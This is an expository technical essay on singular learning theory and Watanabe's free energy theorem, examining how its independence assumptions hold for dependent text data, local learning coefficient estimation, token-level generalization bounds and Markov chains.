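# Singular learning theory when training data are dependent or change over time

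## What the free energy theorem says and where it uses independent samples

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe has developed since the late 1990s. It studies models in which many different parameter settings produce the same probability distribution, such as neural networks, mixture models and hidden Markov models. The standard large-sample results of Bayesian statistics fail for these models because they assume a single best parameter with a bowl-shaped loss around it. Watanabe used algebraic geometry to derive results that replace them. Some AI safety researchers have taken up the theory. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, presents it as an account of why some solutions that fit the training data also predict well on new data. The account is exact for Bayesian learning, but it is an open question how far it applies to gradient descent, the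 procedure used to train real networks.

Watanabe's theorems assume independent samples from one fixed distribution. But in text, each word depends on the words before it, and developers often change the mixture of sources during training. Whether a given result still holds for text depends on how its proof uses independence, so we start with the central theorem and its proof.

### A coin with one parameter and a coin with two

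A statistical model is a family of distributions p(x | w), one for each value of a parameter w. A prior φ(w) spreads probability over the parameters before any data arrive. Take a coin whose chance of heads is w, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. After n tosses X₁, …, X_n, the posterior is the prior reweighted by the probability that each w gave to those tosses. The empirical loss L_n(w) is the average of −log p(X_i | w) over the tosses seen, and the population loss L(w) is the expected value of the same quantity for a fresh toss. The free energy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model and prior together give to the whole data set:

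F_n = −log ∫ φ(w) p(X₁ | w) ⋯ p(X_n | w) dw = −log ∫ φ(w) exp(−n L_n(w)) dw

For ten tosses with five heads, in a particular order, the integral is 1/2772 and F_n is 7.93 (logarithms here are natural). Someone who knew the coin was fair would have given the same tosses probability 1/1024, which has a negative logarithm of 6.93. F_n is 1.00 higher because w is unknown. For 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, this excess is 3.23, so it grows by 2.23 when n grows a hundredfold, close to ½ log 100 = 2.30.

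In a regular model, distinct parameters give distinct distributions and the loss curves upward in every direction at the optimum. The posterior then concentrates in a ball of radius about n^(−1/2) around the best parameter. With d parameters, this ball has prior probability of order n^(−d/2), and minus the logarithm of that is (d/2) log n, so the coefficient of log n is half the parameter count.

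Now describe the same coin differently: let the chance of heads be ½ + ab, with a and b both between −½ and ½. If the coin is fair, every point with a = 0 or b = 0 is exactly right, and the best parameters form two crossing lines. No ball fits around them. The rule for regular models would charge log n for the two parameters, which is too much, since most of the freedom in (a, b) makes no difference to anything the coin does. This model is singular. Watanabe's theorem gives the correct charge:

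F_n = n L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1)

Here w₀ is a parameter that minimises the population loss, and O_p(1) is a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as n grows. The number λ is the learning coefficient and the integer m is its multiplicity. In a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1.

The formula also describes which region of parameter space holds most of the posterior at a given n. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (Watanabe, 2024) shows that if the prior is cut into pieces, each with its own lowest loss L(w_k) and coefficient λ_k, then to leading order F_n is the smallest of the sums n L(w_k) + λ_k log n. Suppose one region has a loss higher than another's by 0.01 but a coefficient lower by 10. Based on these two terms alone, it holds most of the posterior until n reaches roughly 9,100, after which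 the region with the lower loss does.

A related law holds for prediction. When some parameter reproduces the truth exactly (the realizable case), the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the truth and the Bayesian prediction is λ/n to leading order. Watanabe (2022), in *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source*, compared this with simulations in which a model estimated an 8-by-8 matrix of rank 2 as a product of two factors with inner dimension 6. The learning coefficient λ is 24 in this case, so the expected error with 200 samples is about 0.12. The mean over 200 trials was 0.117. Replacing λ with half the dimension of the set of matrices that the model can produce, which is 30, would have given 0.15.

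### The learning coefficient as a volume and as a pole

Write K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀) for the excess population loss, and V(ε) for the prior probability of the parameters with K(w) ≤ ε. As ε shrinks to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c, and this defines λ and m. A small λ means that nearly optimal parameters are plentiful.

The second definition uses the zeta function ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw. The integral converges when z has positive real part, and the function extends to the whole complex plane except for poles at negative rational numbers. The pole closest to zero is at −λ and has order m. To see why the definitions agree, suppose V(t) = t^λ for t between 0 and 1. Then ζ(z) = ∫ t^z λt^(λ−1) dt = λ/(z + λ), which has its pole at −λ. A logarithmic factor in V raises the order of the pole.

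Two losses on the square −1 ≤ a, b ≤ 1, with a uniform prior, show the difference a singularity makes. For K = a² + b², the parameters with K ≤ ε fill a disc of area πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1, as in a regular model with two parameters. In polar coordinates, the part of the zeta function near the optimum is a multiple of ∫ r^(2z+1) dr = 1/(2z + 2), which has a simple pole at −1.

For K = a²b², the condition K ≤ ε means |ab| ≤ √ε, which gives a region lying along both axes. In the quarter where a and b are positive, its area is √ε + ∫_√ε^1 (√ε/a) da = √ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The other three quarters have the same area. The exponent of ε is ½ and one logarithm appears, so λ = ½ and m = 2. The zeta function factorises into (∫ a^(2z) da)² = 1/(2z + 1)², with a double pole at −½. At ε = 0.0001, the region around the axes takes up 5.6 per cent of the square, and the disc takes up 0.008 per cent.

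Watanabe's review lists rules for finding coefficients directly. When two losses depend on separate parameters, the coefficient of their sum is the sum of their coefficients, and the coefficient of their product is the smaller of the two. Since a² and b² each have coefficient ½, a² + b² has coefficient 1 and a²b² has coefficient ½. Losses that bound each other up to constant factors also share a coefficient. This rule applies to a coin whose chance of heads is ½ + ab. Its excess loss, −½ log(1 − 4a²b²), lies between constant multiples of a²b², so its free energy penalty is ½ log n − log log n. At a million tosses this penalty is 4.3, compared with 13.8 for a regular two-parameter model.

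λ also depends on the prior. If the prior is positive at the optimal parameters, λ is at most d/2. Jeffreys' prior, which is built from the Fisher information (a measure of how sharply the distribution responds to the parameter), is zero at singularities, and with it λ is at least d/2.

Nobody can survey all the optimal parameters of a large network, so researchers look near one of them. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) draw a small ball around a local minimum of the population loss and apply the volume definition inside it. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. Once the error is small, halving it again takes about λ more bits of precision in specifying the parameter. The local free energy then follows the same formula with the local λ and m, provided that no equally good parameter in the ball is more degenerate than the centre. Researchers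 can't observe the population loss, so they estimate the LLC from training data by sampling parameters near the trained weights.

### The proof and its three uses of the sampling assumption

Troiani and Murfet (2026) list the theorem's hypotheses in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*. The data are n independent draws from one distribution q. The parameter set is compact, with a boundary described by analytic inequalities, and the prior is smooth enough. The log-likelihood ratio f(x, w) = log p(x | w₀) − log p(x | w), whose mean is K(w), is analytic in w. It also has relatively finite variance, meaning that its mean square is at most a constant times K(w). This implies that all optimal parameters give the same distribution.

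This last hypothesis can fail even when the samples are independent. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, notes that it holds in realizable or regular cases but not, in general, for a singular model that cannot represent the true distribution. Lau and colleagues say they do not know how reasonable it is for real data.

The proof starts by taking the loss at w₀ outside the integral:

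F_n = n L_n(w₀) − log ∫ exp(−n K_n(w)) φ(w) dw

where K_n(w) = L_n(w) − L_n(w₀) is the empirical version of K(w). This is algebra. It holds for any data whatever, so long as the model multiplies together one factor per sample. What remains is to find how fast the integral shrinks.

**A fixed population loss.** Watanabe compares K_n with a fixed function K. Every sample has the same distribution q, so the expected value of L_n(w) is the same function L(w) at every n, whether or not the samples are independent. If q changed from sample to sample, the expected loss would change with n and its minimisers might change too, so there would be no single K whose small-loss volumes define λ.

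**Convergence of the empirical loss.** The proof must also show that parameters far from the optimum contribute negligibly to the integral. In the 2012 paper, Watanabe uses the scaled difference η_n(w) = √n (K(w) − K_n(w)), whose largest absolute value over the parameter set converges in distribution. Hence K_n stays within order 1/√n of K at all parameters simultaneously. Wherever K(w) exceeds n^(−r), for some r below ½, the exponent n K_n(w) is at least n^(1−r) minus a random multiple of √n, so the integrand is negligible. Convergence at each parameter separately would not be enough, because a few parameters whose empirical losses were low by chance could then dominate the integral.

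Near the optimum, the argument uses a theorem of Heisuke Hironaka, which gives new coordinates u = (u₁, …, u_d) in which even a complicated zero set becomes a crossing of coordinate planes. In each patch K equals r(u)², where r(u) is a product of powers u₁^(k₁) ⋯ u_d^(k_d), and the prior, with the volume factor from the change of coordinates, is a positive function times a product of powers |u_j|^(h_j). Then λ is the smallest of the ratios (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all patches, and m is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that attain it. The loss a²b² already has this form, with both ratios equal to ½. For a² + b², substituting a = u and b = uv gives the loss u²(1 + v²) and the volume factor |u|, so the ratio is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Watanabe also finds λ = ¾ for a three-parameter loss from a small neural network, (ab + c)² + a²b⁴, where a parameter count would give 3/2.

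**A Gaussian limit for the fluctuations.** In the new coordinates the log-likelihood ratio also factorises, into r(u) times a well-behaved function c(x, u) whose mean is r(u). This gives

n K_n = n r(u)² − √n r(u) ξ_n(u), with ξ_n(u) = (1/√n) Σ (r(u) − c(X_i, u))

Where n r² is of order one, the noise term √n r ξ_n is also of order one, so the noise never becomes negligible in the region that matters. The proof therefore requires ξ_n to converge. ξ_n is a sum of n independent terms with mean zero, divided by √n, and it converges to a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. The 2012 paper takes this limit theorem, like the one for η_n, from Watanabe's 2009 book.

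Substituting t = n r² turns the integral into (log n)^(m−1)/n^λ times a random factor built from ∫ t^(λ−1) exp(−t + √t ξ_n) dt. The negative logarithm of the integral is therefore λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a bounded random term.

The resolution of singularities, λ, m and the power t^(λ−1) are geometric. They depend only on the prior and K, so once K is fixed, the order or dependence of the samples cannot affect them. The uniform convergence of K_n and the Gaussian limit of ξ_n are probabilistic. Both can hold for some dependent sequences, but each case needs its own proof. The existence of L matters to both parts, because it is a property of the data source and the geometric part has no function to analyze without it.

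Suppose a data set records every draw twice, as X₁, X₁, X₂, X₂ and so on, and a modeller treats the n entries as n independent samples. The population loss is unchanged, L_n still converges to it, and the fluctuations are still Gaussian in the limit, with twice the variance. The free energy keeps its λ log n term, and only the bounded term changes. However, the λ/n law for prediction error fails. In a regular realizable model with d parameters, the law gives an expected error of d/(2n), but the actual value is d/n to leading order because only n/2 draws carry information. Relatively finite variance does not prevent this, because it bounds the mean square of one term and does not restrict the covariances between terms.

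### What a product model commits the modeller to

Watanabe's 2022 paper gives an argument that seems to make the sampling assumption unavoidable. A modeller who chooses a distribution p(x | w) for single samples, multiplies it over samples, and averages over a prior has assigned a probability to every possible data set. Reordering the samples leaves that probability unchanged, because a product does not depend on the order of its factors, so the modeller is treating the samples as exchangeable. By de Finetti's theorem, a sequence that is exchangeable at every length behaves as though someone had first drawn a distribution q at random from some law Q and then drawn every sample independently from q. The model and prior are one special case of such a pair (q, Q). Watanabe concludes that it is a contradiction to accept the model and prior but deny that any q and Q exist.

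This is sound as a claim about the modeller's commitments. In the coin example with a uniform prior, five heads followed by five tails has probability 1/2772, and so do ten tosses that strictly alternate. The model is wrong for anyone who thinks the order carries information, because it has no parameter for how one toss depends on the previous one. No number of alternating tosses would lead this modeller to predict that a tail follows a head.

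The argument does not show that the data are exchangeable. Choosing a product model does not make text any more exchangeable, and the clerk's doubled record stays doubled whatever the modeller believes. The convergence steps in the proof concern how the samples actually behave. Watanabe grants much of this. He allows that q and Q may exist only in the modeller's mathematical analysis, in which case evaluating the model shows its adequacy only within that analysis and cannot be considered objective. He also insists that the model and prior are fictional candidates, so a commitment to exchangeability that follows from them is presumably fictional too.

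The argument is limited in two other ways. First, de Finetti's theorem requires exchangeability at every length. If both balls are drawn from an urn containing one red and one black, the two orders are equally likely, but no mixture of independent draws could rule out two balls of the same colour. Second, a modeller who lets each observation depend on earlier ones, as in a Markov chain, has not chosen a product over observations and so does not make that commitment. Watanabe wrote in 2022 that the methods for evaluating models and priors in dependent cases such as time series were "not yet fully constructed".

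### Three weaker properties

Probability theory has several conditions weaker than independence that can do part of its work.

A sequence is *stationary* if any block of consecutive terms has the same joint distribution wherever the block starts. An example is weather that starts as sun or rain with even odds and repeats the previous day's state with probability 0.9. When the data are stationary, the population loss is the same at every step, as long as the loss at each step depends on the same number of neighbouring terms.

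A stationary sequence is *ergodic* if long-run averages along a single realisation converge to the expected values. For example, in one long record of that weather, the share of rainy days tends to one half. De Finetti's mixtures generally lack this property. Suppose someone picks at random between two coins, with chances of heads 0.2 and 0.8, and tosses the chosen coin for ever. The sequence is stationary, but the share of heads tends to 0.2 or 0.8, not the expected 0.5. Ergodicity makes L_n(w) converge to L(w) at each parameter, but it gives no rate, and the proof needs errors of order 1/√n across all parameters at once.

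A term is a *martingale difference* if its expected value, given everything earlier in the sequence, is zero. An example is a gambler's winnings on each toss of a fair coin, when the gambler sets the stake after seeing the earlier tosses. The winnings depend on one another through the stakes, but they are uncorrelated, so the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, as it is for independent terms. Under further conditions on those variances and on the size of single terms, the sum divided by √n has a Gaussian limit. For this result to replace independence in the proof, the limit must hold for ξ_n as a random function of u, not only at each u separately.

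## Text windows treated as independent samples

The easiest way to apply Watanabe's theorem to text is to treat a block of tokens, rather than a single token, as one sample. Each token depends on the tokens before it, but a block of a thousand tokens from one web page depends little on a block from another. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, use this approach to apply the theory to transformers, the networks behind current language models. They treat each context, a string of fixed length, as one sample and assume that contexts are drawn independently from a large corpus.

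A transformer gives a probability for each next token, given the ones before it. The chain rule of probability combines these into a probability for the whole context. For four tokens,

p(x₁x₂x₃x₄ | w) = q(x₁) p(x₂ | x₁, w) p(x₃ | x₁x₂, w) p(x₄ | x₁x₂x₃, w)

where q(x₁) is the frequency of the first token, which the network does not model. Minus the logarithm of this product is the sum of the next-token losses, plus a term that does not involve w. Ordinary next-token training minimises that sum, so it is maximum likelihood for a model of contexts. Chen and Murfet point out that one could just as well describe the same loss as predicting the second half of each context from the first, together with the first half.

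When each context is treated as one sample x, the model p(x | w) includes any dependence between its tokens, however strong, just as a model of images includes the dependence between neighbouring pixels. Watanabe's proof uses the sampling assumption three times, each time only for how one context relates to another. If contexts are drawn independently from one distribution, the proof still holds, provided that the theorem's other hypotheses do. Those hypotheses are not always met; for example, a network with ReLU activations is not analytic in its weights.

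### Counting contexts or tokens

A corpus of 10⁶ contexts with 1,024 token predictions each contains about 10⁹ predictions. Log n is 13.8 if n counts contexts and 20.7 if it counts tokens, so the penalty λ log n looks about 50% larger when n counts tokens.

Let k(w) be the excess population loss per token, so that the excess per context is K(w) = 1,024 k(w). With N = 1,024n tokens, the exponent in the free energy integral is n K(w) on one count and N k(w) on the other. These are the same number, so F_n is the same too. λ is also unchanged. The parameters with K(w) ≤ ε are those with k(w) ≤ ε/1,024, and dividing ε by 1,024 in the volume law c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1) alters the constant in front and leaves the exponent alone. The two penalties are related by

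λ log N = λ log n + λ log 1,024 = λ log n + 6.93 λ

If the context length is fixed, the last term does not grow with n, so it is part of the bounded remainder. The log log term also changes, by 0.41(m − 1) at a million contexts, but this difference shrinks to zero as n grows.

A constant can still be large, and with λ = 100 it is 693 nats (units of natural logarithm). Estimating λ by dividing a measured penalty by log n would then give answers that differ by a factor of 1.5, depending on which count is used for n. Comparing two sample sizes avoids the problem, because going from 10⁶ to 10⁸ contexts adds 4.61λ to the penalty with either count.

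The prediction law agrees too, since an expected error of λ/n per context is λ/N per token. This case differs from the doubled record, where the second copy of each draw contributed nothing but the modeller treated it as a fresh draw. A transformer conditions each token on the earlier ones. In a realizable model, the derivative of each next-token loss at the true parameter is a martingale difference, so successive derivatives are uncorrelated and the information in successive predictions adds up.

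All of this requires a fixed context length. If developers lengthen the context as the data grow, the population loss changes, and λ may change too. In the extreme case, the data are one unbroken sequence treated as a single context, so there is no average over contexts and the theorem needs a different proof.

### Whether the contexts are independent

Whether text windows are independent samples depends on what is taken as the "true distribution". If it is the corpus itself, a finite list of M windows, and the sampler picks from this list at random with replacement, then the draws are independent even when the windows are similar. But L(w) is then the average loss over the corpus, so a parameter that had memorised the whole list would be optimal, and the λ/n law applies to predictions on further windows drawn from the same corpus.

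Training usually draws from the list without replacement. This multiplies the variance of L_n(w) by (M − n)/(M − 1) relative to sampling with replacement, and after one full pass L_n equals L exactly. The λ log n term remains because it comes from the shape of L.

The other candidate for the data distribution is the one that generated the corpus. L(w) is then the loss on new text, which is usually what people care about, but independence is harder to defend because windows from one document share an author, a topic and a set of names. Different documents may be roughly independent, apart from copies and quotations.

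A standard calculation shows how much this matters. Take some quantity measured on each window, such as the difference in loss between two parameters. Suppose that it has correlation ρ between windows of the same document and no correlation across documents, and that each document supplies r windows. The variance of the average over n windows is then 1 + (r − 1)ρ times what independence would give, so the effective sample size is

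n_eff = n / (1 + (r − 1)ρ)

For 10⁶ windows from 100,000 documents, r is 10. Then n_eff is about 526,000 if ρ = 0.1, about 182,000 if ρ = 0.5, and 100,000 (the number of documents) if ρ = 1.

As with the doubled record, the free energy keeps its λ log n term, but the prediction error increases. In a regular realizable model with ρ = 0.1 for every component of the derivative, the expected error is d/(2n_eff), or 1.9 times the usual d/(2n). Within a corpus, n_eff varies with what is being learned, because ρ is high for names and topic words and low for punctuation. The same corpus can therefore provide a much larger effective sample for learning grammar than for learning about medieval coinage.

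Correlations in text also fade slowly. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) measured how the correlation between two tokens falls with the distance between them. The correlation falls roughly as distance to the power −0.88 in TinyStories, a set of machine-written children's stories, and −0.94 in WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. Because both exponents are between −1 and 0, the sum of the correlations over all distances would diverge if this decay continued forever in one long text, and the variance of an average could then fall more slowly than 1/n. But documents end, which keeps the sum finite. In WikiText the slope also changes beyond about 32 tokens, so the fitted exponent is weak evidence about windows a thousand tokens apart.

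Developers often pack short documents together by joining them end to end, with a marker between them, and cutting the result into windows. One window may then hold the end of a recipe and the start of a court ruling. Packing mainly changes which distribution the windows come from. It makes two windows dependent only where a cut splits a document between them. Shuffling moves those windows apart in the training order, but both stay in the sample, so the dependence remains.

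Chen and Murfet's analysis also assumes that a short string has the same distribution wherever it appears in the context, although the chain rule holds without this assumption. Windows cut at random positions from a long stream roughly satisfy the assumption, but windows that always start at the beginning of a document do not, because the opening of an article is unlike its middle.

Repeated epochs cause the same problem as the doubled record. Counting E passes over n contexts as nE fresh samples adds λ log E to the penalty, or 2.30λ for ten passes, but adds no information for prediction. If E grows while n stays fixed, the posterior concentrates on the minimisers of the empirical loss, and the geometry of the population loss no longer matters. A changing mixture of sources causes a different problem, because the contexts may be independent but not identically distributed.

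### Estimating the LLC by sampling

The estimator that Lau and colleagues introduced uses a posterior concentrated around the trained weights w*, with density proportional to

exp(−nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2) |w − w*|²)

The inverse temperature β scales the influence of the data, and γ is the strength of a spring that holds the samples near w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ (average of L_n(w) over the samples − L_n(w*))

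We can see why this gives λ by leaving out the spring and the noise and writing t = nβK(w). By the volume law with m = 1, the prior density of t near the optimum is proportional to t^(λ−1), and the posterior multiplies it by e^(−t). The average of t is therefore ∫t^λ e^(−t) dt divided by ∫t^(λ−1) e^(−t) dt, which equals λ. The samples thus have an average excess loss of λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives λ.

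The recommended value in Watanabe's theory is β = 1/log n. The noise term in the exponent is √t ξ_n for the ordinary posterior and becomes √(βt) ξ_n when β is included, so a small β damps it. With a million contexts, the noise term is 0.27 times its usual size. Correlated windows inflate ξ_n, so a small β also limits the harm they do.

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) produces the samples. Each step computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch of contexts and changes the weights by

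(ε/2) (−nβ × gradient + γ(w* − w)) + Gaussian noise of variance ε

The recommended β is hard to use in practice because, as n grows, the step size ε must shrink to keep the updates stable, and the gradient term dominates the noise. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, therefore replaced n with the batch size of 100 when setting the temperature. This makes nβ = 100/log 100 = 21.7, whereas the recommended value for the five million contexts in their training data would have been about 324,000.

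A quadratic loss shows what such a choice does. Suppose that the loss rises as cu²/2 with distance u from w* along some direction. This direction should contribute ½ to λ. With the spring included, its contribution is

½ × nβc / (nβc + γ)

Chen and Murfet give nβ = 10 and γ = 300 as settings for Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters. At these values, a direction with curvature c = 30 contributes ¼, and one with c = 3 contributes 0.045. Very sharply curved directions count almost in full, while gently curved ones barely count. Raising the inverse temperature β makes gently curved directions contribute more, so β acts as a resolution setting.

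### Which patterns in the data affect the estimate

Chen and Murfet reach a similar conclusion starting from the data. They arrange the probabilities q(y | x) that string y follows string x in a matrix and apply a singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a weighted sum of simple patterns, which they call modes. In the Pile, a large public text collection, one mode connects "in order", "in response" and "were subjected" with the next token "to". Another connects an opening bracket and the text after it with the closing bracket. In the simplest case, where y always follows x and never follows anything else, the mode's weight is the square root of the probability of x. If x has probability one in a million, the weight is 0.001.

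Dropping the modes below some cutoff, and taking the nearest probability distribution that the remaining ones can form, gives what Chen and Murfet call the effective distribution. Their theorem concerns two SGLD chains that start from the same weights and receive the same noise. One uses gradients from the true distribution and the other from the effective one. The theorem assumes that, everywhere the chains go, exchanging the two distributions changes the gradient of the population loss by less than A and the loss itself by less than B. At each step the difference in gradients pushes the chains apart a little and the spring draws them back together, so the gap between them stays bounded. For a constant step size, and for large enough samples and batches, the two LLC estimates then differ with high probability by at most about

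nβQA / (γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβB

where Q bounds the slope of the loss and M its curvature. With the Pythia settings, Q = 10 and M = 20, this comes to 10A + 20B. For the estimates to agree within 1, A and B would have to be a few hundredths.

The result follows largely from its assumptions, since a sampler that uses only losses and gradients can hardly distinguish two distributions that give nearly the same losses and gradients. The substantive claim is that small modes have so little effect on the losses and gradients of a real network. Chen and Murfet give reasons to expect this (a network with no capacity left to store a rare pair of strings has little gradient towards storing it), but they do not measure A or B.

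The theorem also requires M to be below γ/(nβ), which is 30 for Pythia. Chen and Murfet found no curvature measurements for large transformers, and the figure they cite for a much smaller image network is 150. If nβM is less than γ, each quadratic direction contributes less than ¼ to the estimate, by the formula for such directions, instead of the correct ½. The theorem therefore applies only where the spring dominates, and there the estimate is well below the coefficient in the free energy formula.

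Still, the idea of an effective distribution may help explain why LLC estimates are often stable for weights taken from the middle of training. The definition of the LLC requires w* to be a local minimum of the population loss, and these weights are almost certainly not at one. Chen and Murfet suggest that they may be close to a minimum for the patterns the network has learned so far, but do not claim to have settled the matter. Their bound also gives a reason to think of β as resolution. Since β multiplies both terms, a higher β requires a smaller A and B for the same agreement, which means keeping more of the small modes.

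### A measured LLC curve

Hoogland and colleagues tracked the estimate through the training of a two-layer transformer with 3,355,016 parameters and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. The model made a single pass over five million contexts of 1,024 tokens from the Pile. At each checkpoint, they ran 20 SGLD chains of 200 steps on text held out from training, reusing the same random noise each time to smooth the curve. They marked the end of a stage wherever the curve levelled off.

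| Training steps | Change in loss (nats per token) | Change in LLC estimate | What the network acquired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | attention to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | continuing a sequence as it went earlier in the context |
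| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | no significant change found |

The first four stages appeared in all five runs that Hoogland and colleagues made with different random seeds. In the third stage, the LLC estimate fell while the loss was also falling, so it carried information that the loss did not. The researchers matched the stages to abilities after the fact, and they do not claim that changes in the LLC cause changes in the network.

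The absolute values should be read with more caution. Over the whole run the estimate rose by 57.7, whereas half the parameter count is about 1.7 million. With nβ = 21.7, this rise means that the average gap between the loss of the sampled weights and the loss at w* grew by 2.7 nats per token, more than half of the 4.5 nats by which training reduced the loss. The sampler was exploring a wide region in which much of the network's learning was undone, whereas the volume law describes the limit of small excess loss. The curve can be used to compare checkpoints under one setting, but it does not supply a λ for the free energy formula.

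Hoogland and colleagues also note that their loss, which averages over positions in the context, is not strictly a log-likelihood of independent observations, because each context supplies many overlapping strings. For a second network, trained on regression problems, they compared their estimates with ones from a strict likelihood. Both methods ranked the checkpoints in the same order, and their values were close except at the last checkpoint. For language, Chen and Murfet's chain rule resolves most of the concern about overlapping strings. The averaged loss is the log-likelihood of the context divided by the number of predictions, and this division changes the effective temperature but not λ.

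### Tokens as data points

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, instead count every token as a data point, without assuming that tokens are independent. For a fixed network, the loss on the actual next token minus the expected loss given the context is a martingale difference. By Azuma's inequality, a sum of N bounded martingale differences rarely exceeds a multiple of √N.

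Training chooses the network after seeing the data, so the bound must hold for all candidate networks together. Lotfi and colleagues give each network h a prior probability P(h), which is larger for networks that compress to fewer bits. With probability at least 1 − δ,

average expected loss ≤ average observed loss + Δ √((log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2N)

where Δ is the range of the loss. To keep this range finite, they mix a little uniform probability into the network's predictions.

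Here it does matter whether N counts contexts or tokens. The last term shrinks as 1/√N, so counting windows of 1,024 tokens instead of single tokens would make it 32 times larger. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, stored at 2 bits each, takes about 14 billion bits. With the 1.2 trillion tokens of the Amber dataset, the square root is about 0.064. If the loss has a range of 20 bits, the penalty is 1.3 bits per token. Counting windows would raise it to 41 bits, far worse than the 15 bits per token from random guessing.

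The actual bound for this network is 4.28 bits per token. For the 70-billion-parameter version it is 6.39, because the larger network fits the text better but takes far more bits to describe. Earlier bounds, which counted documents, were better than random guessing only for networks compressed so heavily that their output was ungrammatical.

The quantity on the left of the bound averages over the tokens that might follow each context in the data, such as the different days that could follow "The trial began on". It does not cover contexts missing from the data, so a network could in principle satisfy the bound and still do badly on new ones. Lotfi and colleagues reply that the next token is often hard to predict even in a familiar context, so memorising the one that occurred is not enough. They also approximated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of several sizes, using Llama 2 as a stand-in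 for the true next-token distribution, and found a 97.9 per cent correlation with accuracy on other tasks. This is weak evidence about new contexts because they tested only a few models, all from one family.

The inequality does not require independent documents, although Lotfi and colleagues build their data by joining independent documents and preventing attention across the joins. Unlike the λ/n law, the inequality applies to a particular trained network at a finite sample size, regardless of how the network was trained. However, it is loose, and it only bounds the error from above without describing how the error falls as the data grow.

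### Why learning curves follow power laws

Measured learning curves for language models usually fall as a power of the amount of data, with a small exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues derive that exponent from two statistics of the text. One is the decay of correlations described earlier, with the strongest correlation between tokens at distance s falling as s^(−b). The other is how quickly a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. Given the previous s tokens, this uncertainty approaches its limit as s^(−g).

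With P training tokens, sampling noise in an estimated correlation is of order P^(−1/2). A correlation at distance s stands out from the noise only if s^(−b) is larger than this, so the usable distance grows as P^(1/(2b)). Suppose that the network quickly learns to use everything within that distance. What remains of its excess loss is then mostly due to context it can't yet use. Substituting the usable distance into s^(−g) gives

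excess loss ∝ P^(−g/(2b))

For TinyStories, g is 0.325 and b is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. For WikiText, g is 0.265 and b is 0.94, which gives 0.141. Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on increasing amounts of each dataset, and the measured curves were consistent with both predictions over most of the range. Curves for different context lengths also fell onto a single curve after rescaling by the same two exponents.

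The tests reached usable distances of a few tens of tokens, and the two datasets are small compared with those used for current language models. The assumption that models learn fast within the usable distance is also empirical. Cagnetta and colleagues support it for transformers with separate measurements and expect it to fail for shallow networks and for models based on counting short strings.

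An exponent of 0.185 is far below the exponent of 1 in λ/n. Halving the TinyStories excess takes about 42 times the data, compared with twice the data for an error of λ/n. The two laws describe different regimes, so they do not contradict each other. The λ/n law holds for a fixed, realizable model once n is large enough for the posterior to concentrate around the best parameters. In Cagnetta's account, the network can use longer-range structure as the amount of data grows, so it is still getting closer to the true distribution. Writing the excess as λ/n would require λ to grow as n^0.815.

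Watanabe's rule for competing regions of parameter space shows how this can happen within the theory. Suppose that for every coefficient λ the model has a region whose lowest loss exceeds the optimum by λ^(−a). At sample size n, the posterior favours the region that minimises λ^(−a) + λ(log n)/n. That region has λ proportional to (n/log n)^(1/(1+a)), and its excess loss is proportional to ((log n)/n)^(a/(1+a)). Up to logarithms, this is a power law with exponent a/(1+a), which is always below 1 and is about 0.19 when a = 0.23. Cagnetta's measurements do not establish that transformers have such a family of regions. In a model of fixed size, the family would have to end at some largest λ. With enough data, the excess loss of a realizable model would then fall as λ/n, while any other model would level off at the lowest loss it can reach.

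## One long sequence from a Markov chain

One unbroken sequence has no separate windows to average over, so any averaging must be done along the sequence itself. The simplest source of this kind is a Markov chain, in which the distribution of the next symbol depends only on the current symbol. For k possible symbols, or states, a k-by-k matrix M lists the probability M(j | i) that state j follows state i. Each row sums to one, so the matrix has k(k − 1) free parameters. In this section, n is the number of transitions, and the model takes the first symbol as given.

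### The exact evidence

Suppose the modeller gives each row of the matrix its own uniform prior, the simplest of the Dirichlet priors (densities proportional to products of powers of the probabilities). Let N_ij be the number of times that j follows i, and N_i the number of transitions out of i. The likelihood is the product of the terms M(j | i)^N_ij, so the integral over matrices splits into one integral per row. Strelioff, Crutchfield and Hübler, in *Inferring Markov Chains*, give the result for any Dirichlet prior and any length of memory. For uniform priors and a memory of one step it is

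P(x₁ … x_n | x₀) = ∏_i (k − 1)! N_i1! ⋯ N_ik! / (N_i + k − 1)!

Each factor is the probability that a Bayesian would assign to a particular sequence of results from N_i independent rolls of a k-sided die. The current state only determines which die produces the next symbol.

Stirling's approximation then gives the free energy. In a row whose transitions all have positive probability, the factorial (N_i + k − 1)! exceeds N_i! by a factor of about N_i^(k−1), which costs (k − 1) log N_i. The ratio of N_i! to the product of the N_ij! gives half of that back. What remains is the loss of the best-fitting row, plus ((k − 1)/2) log N_i and a bounded term. If the chain keeps returning to every state, each N_i grows in proportion to n, and the k rows together give

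F_n = n L_n(w₀) + (k(k − 1)/2) log n + O_p(1)

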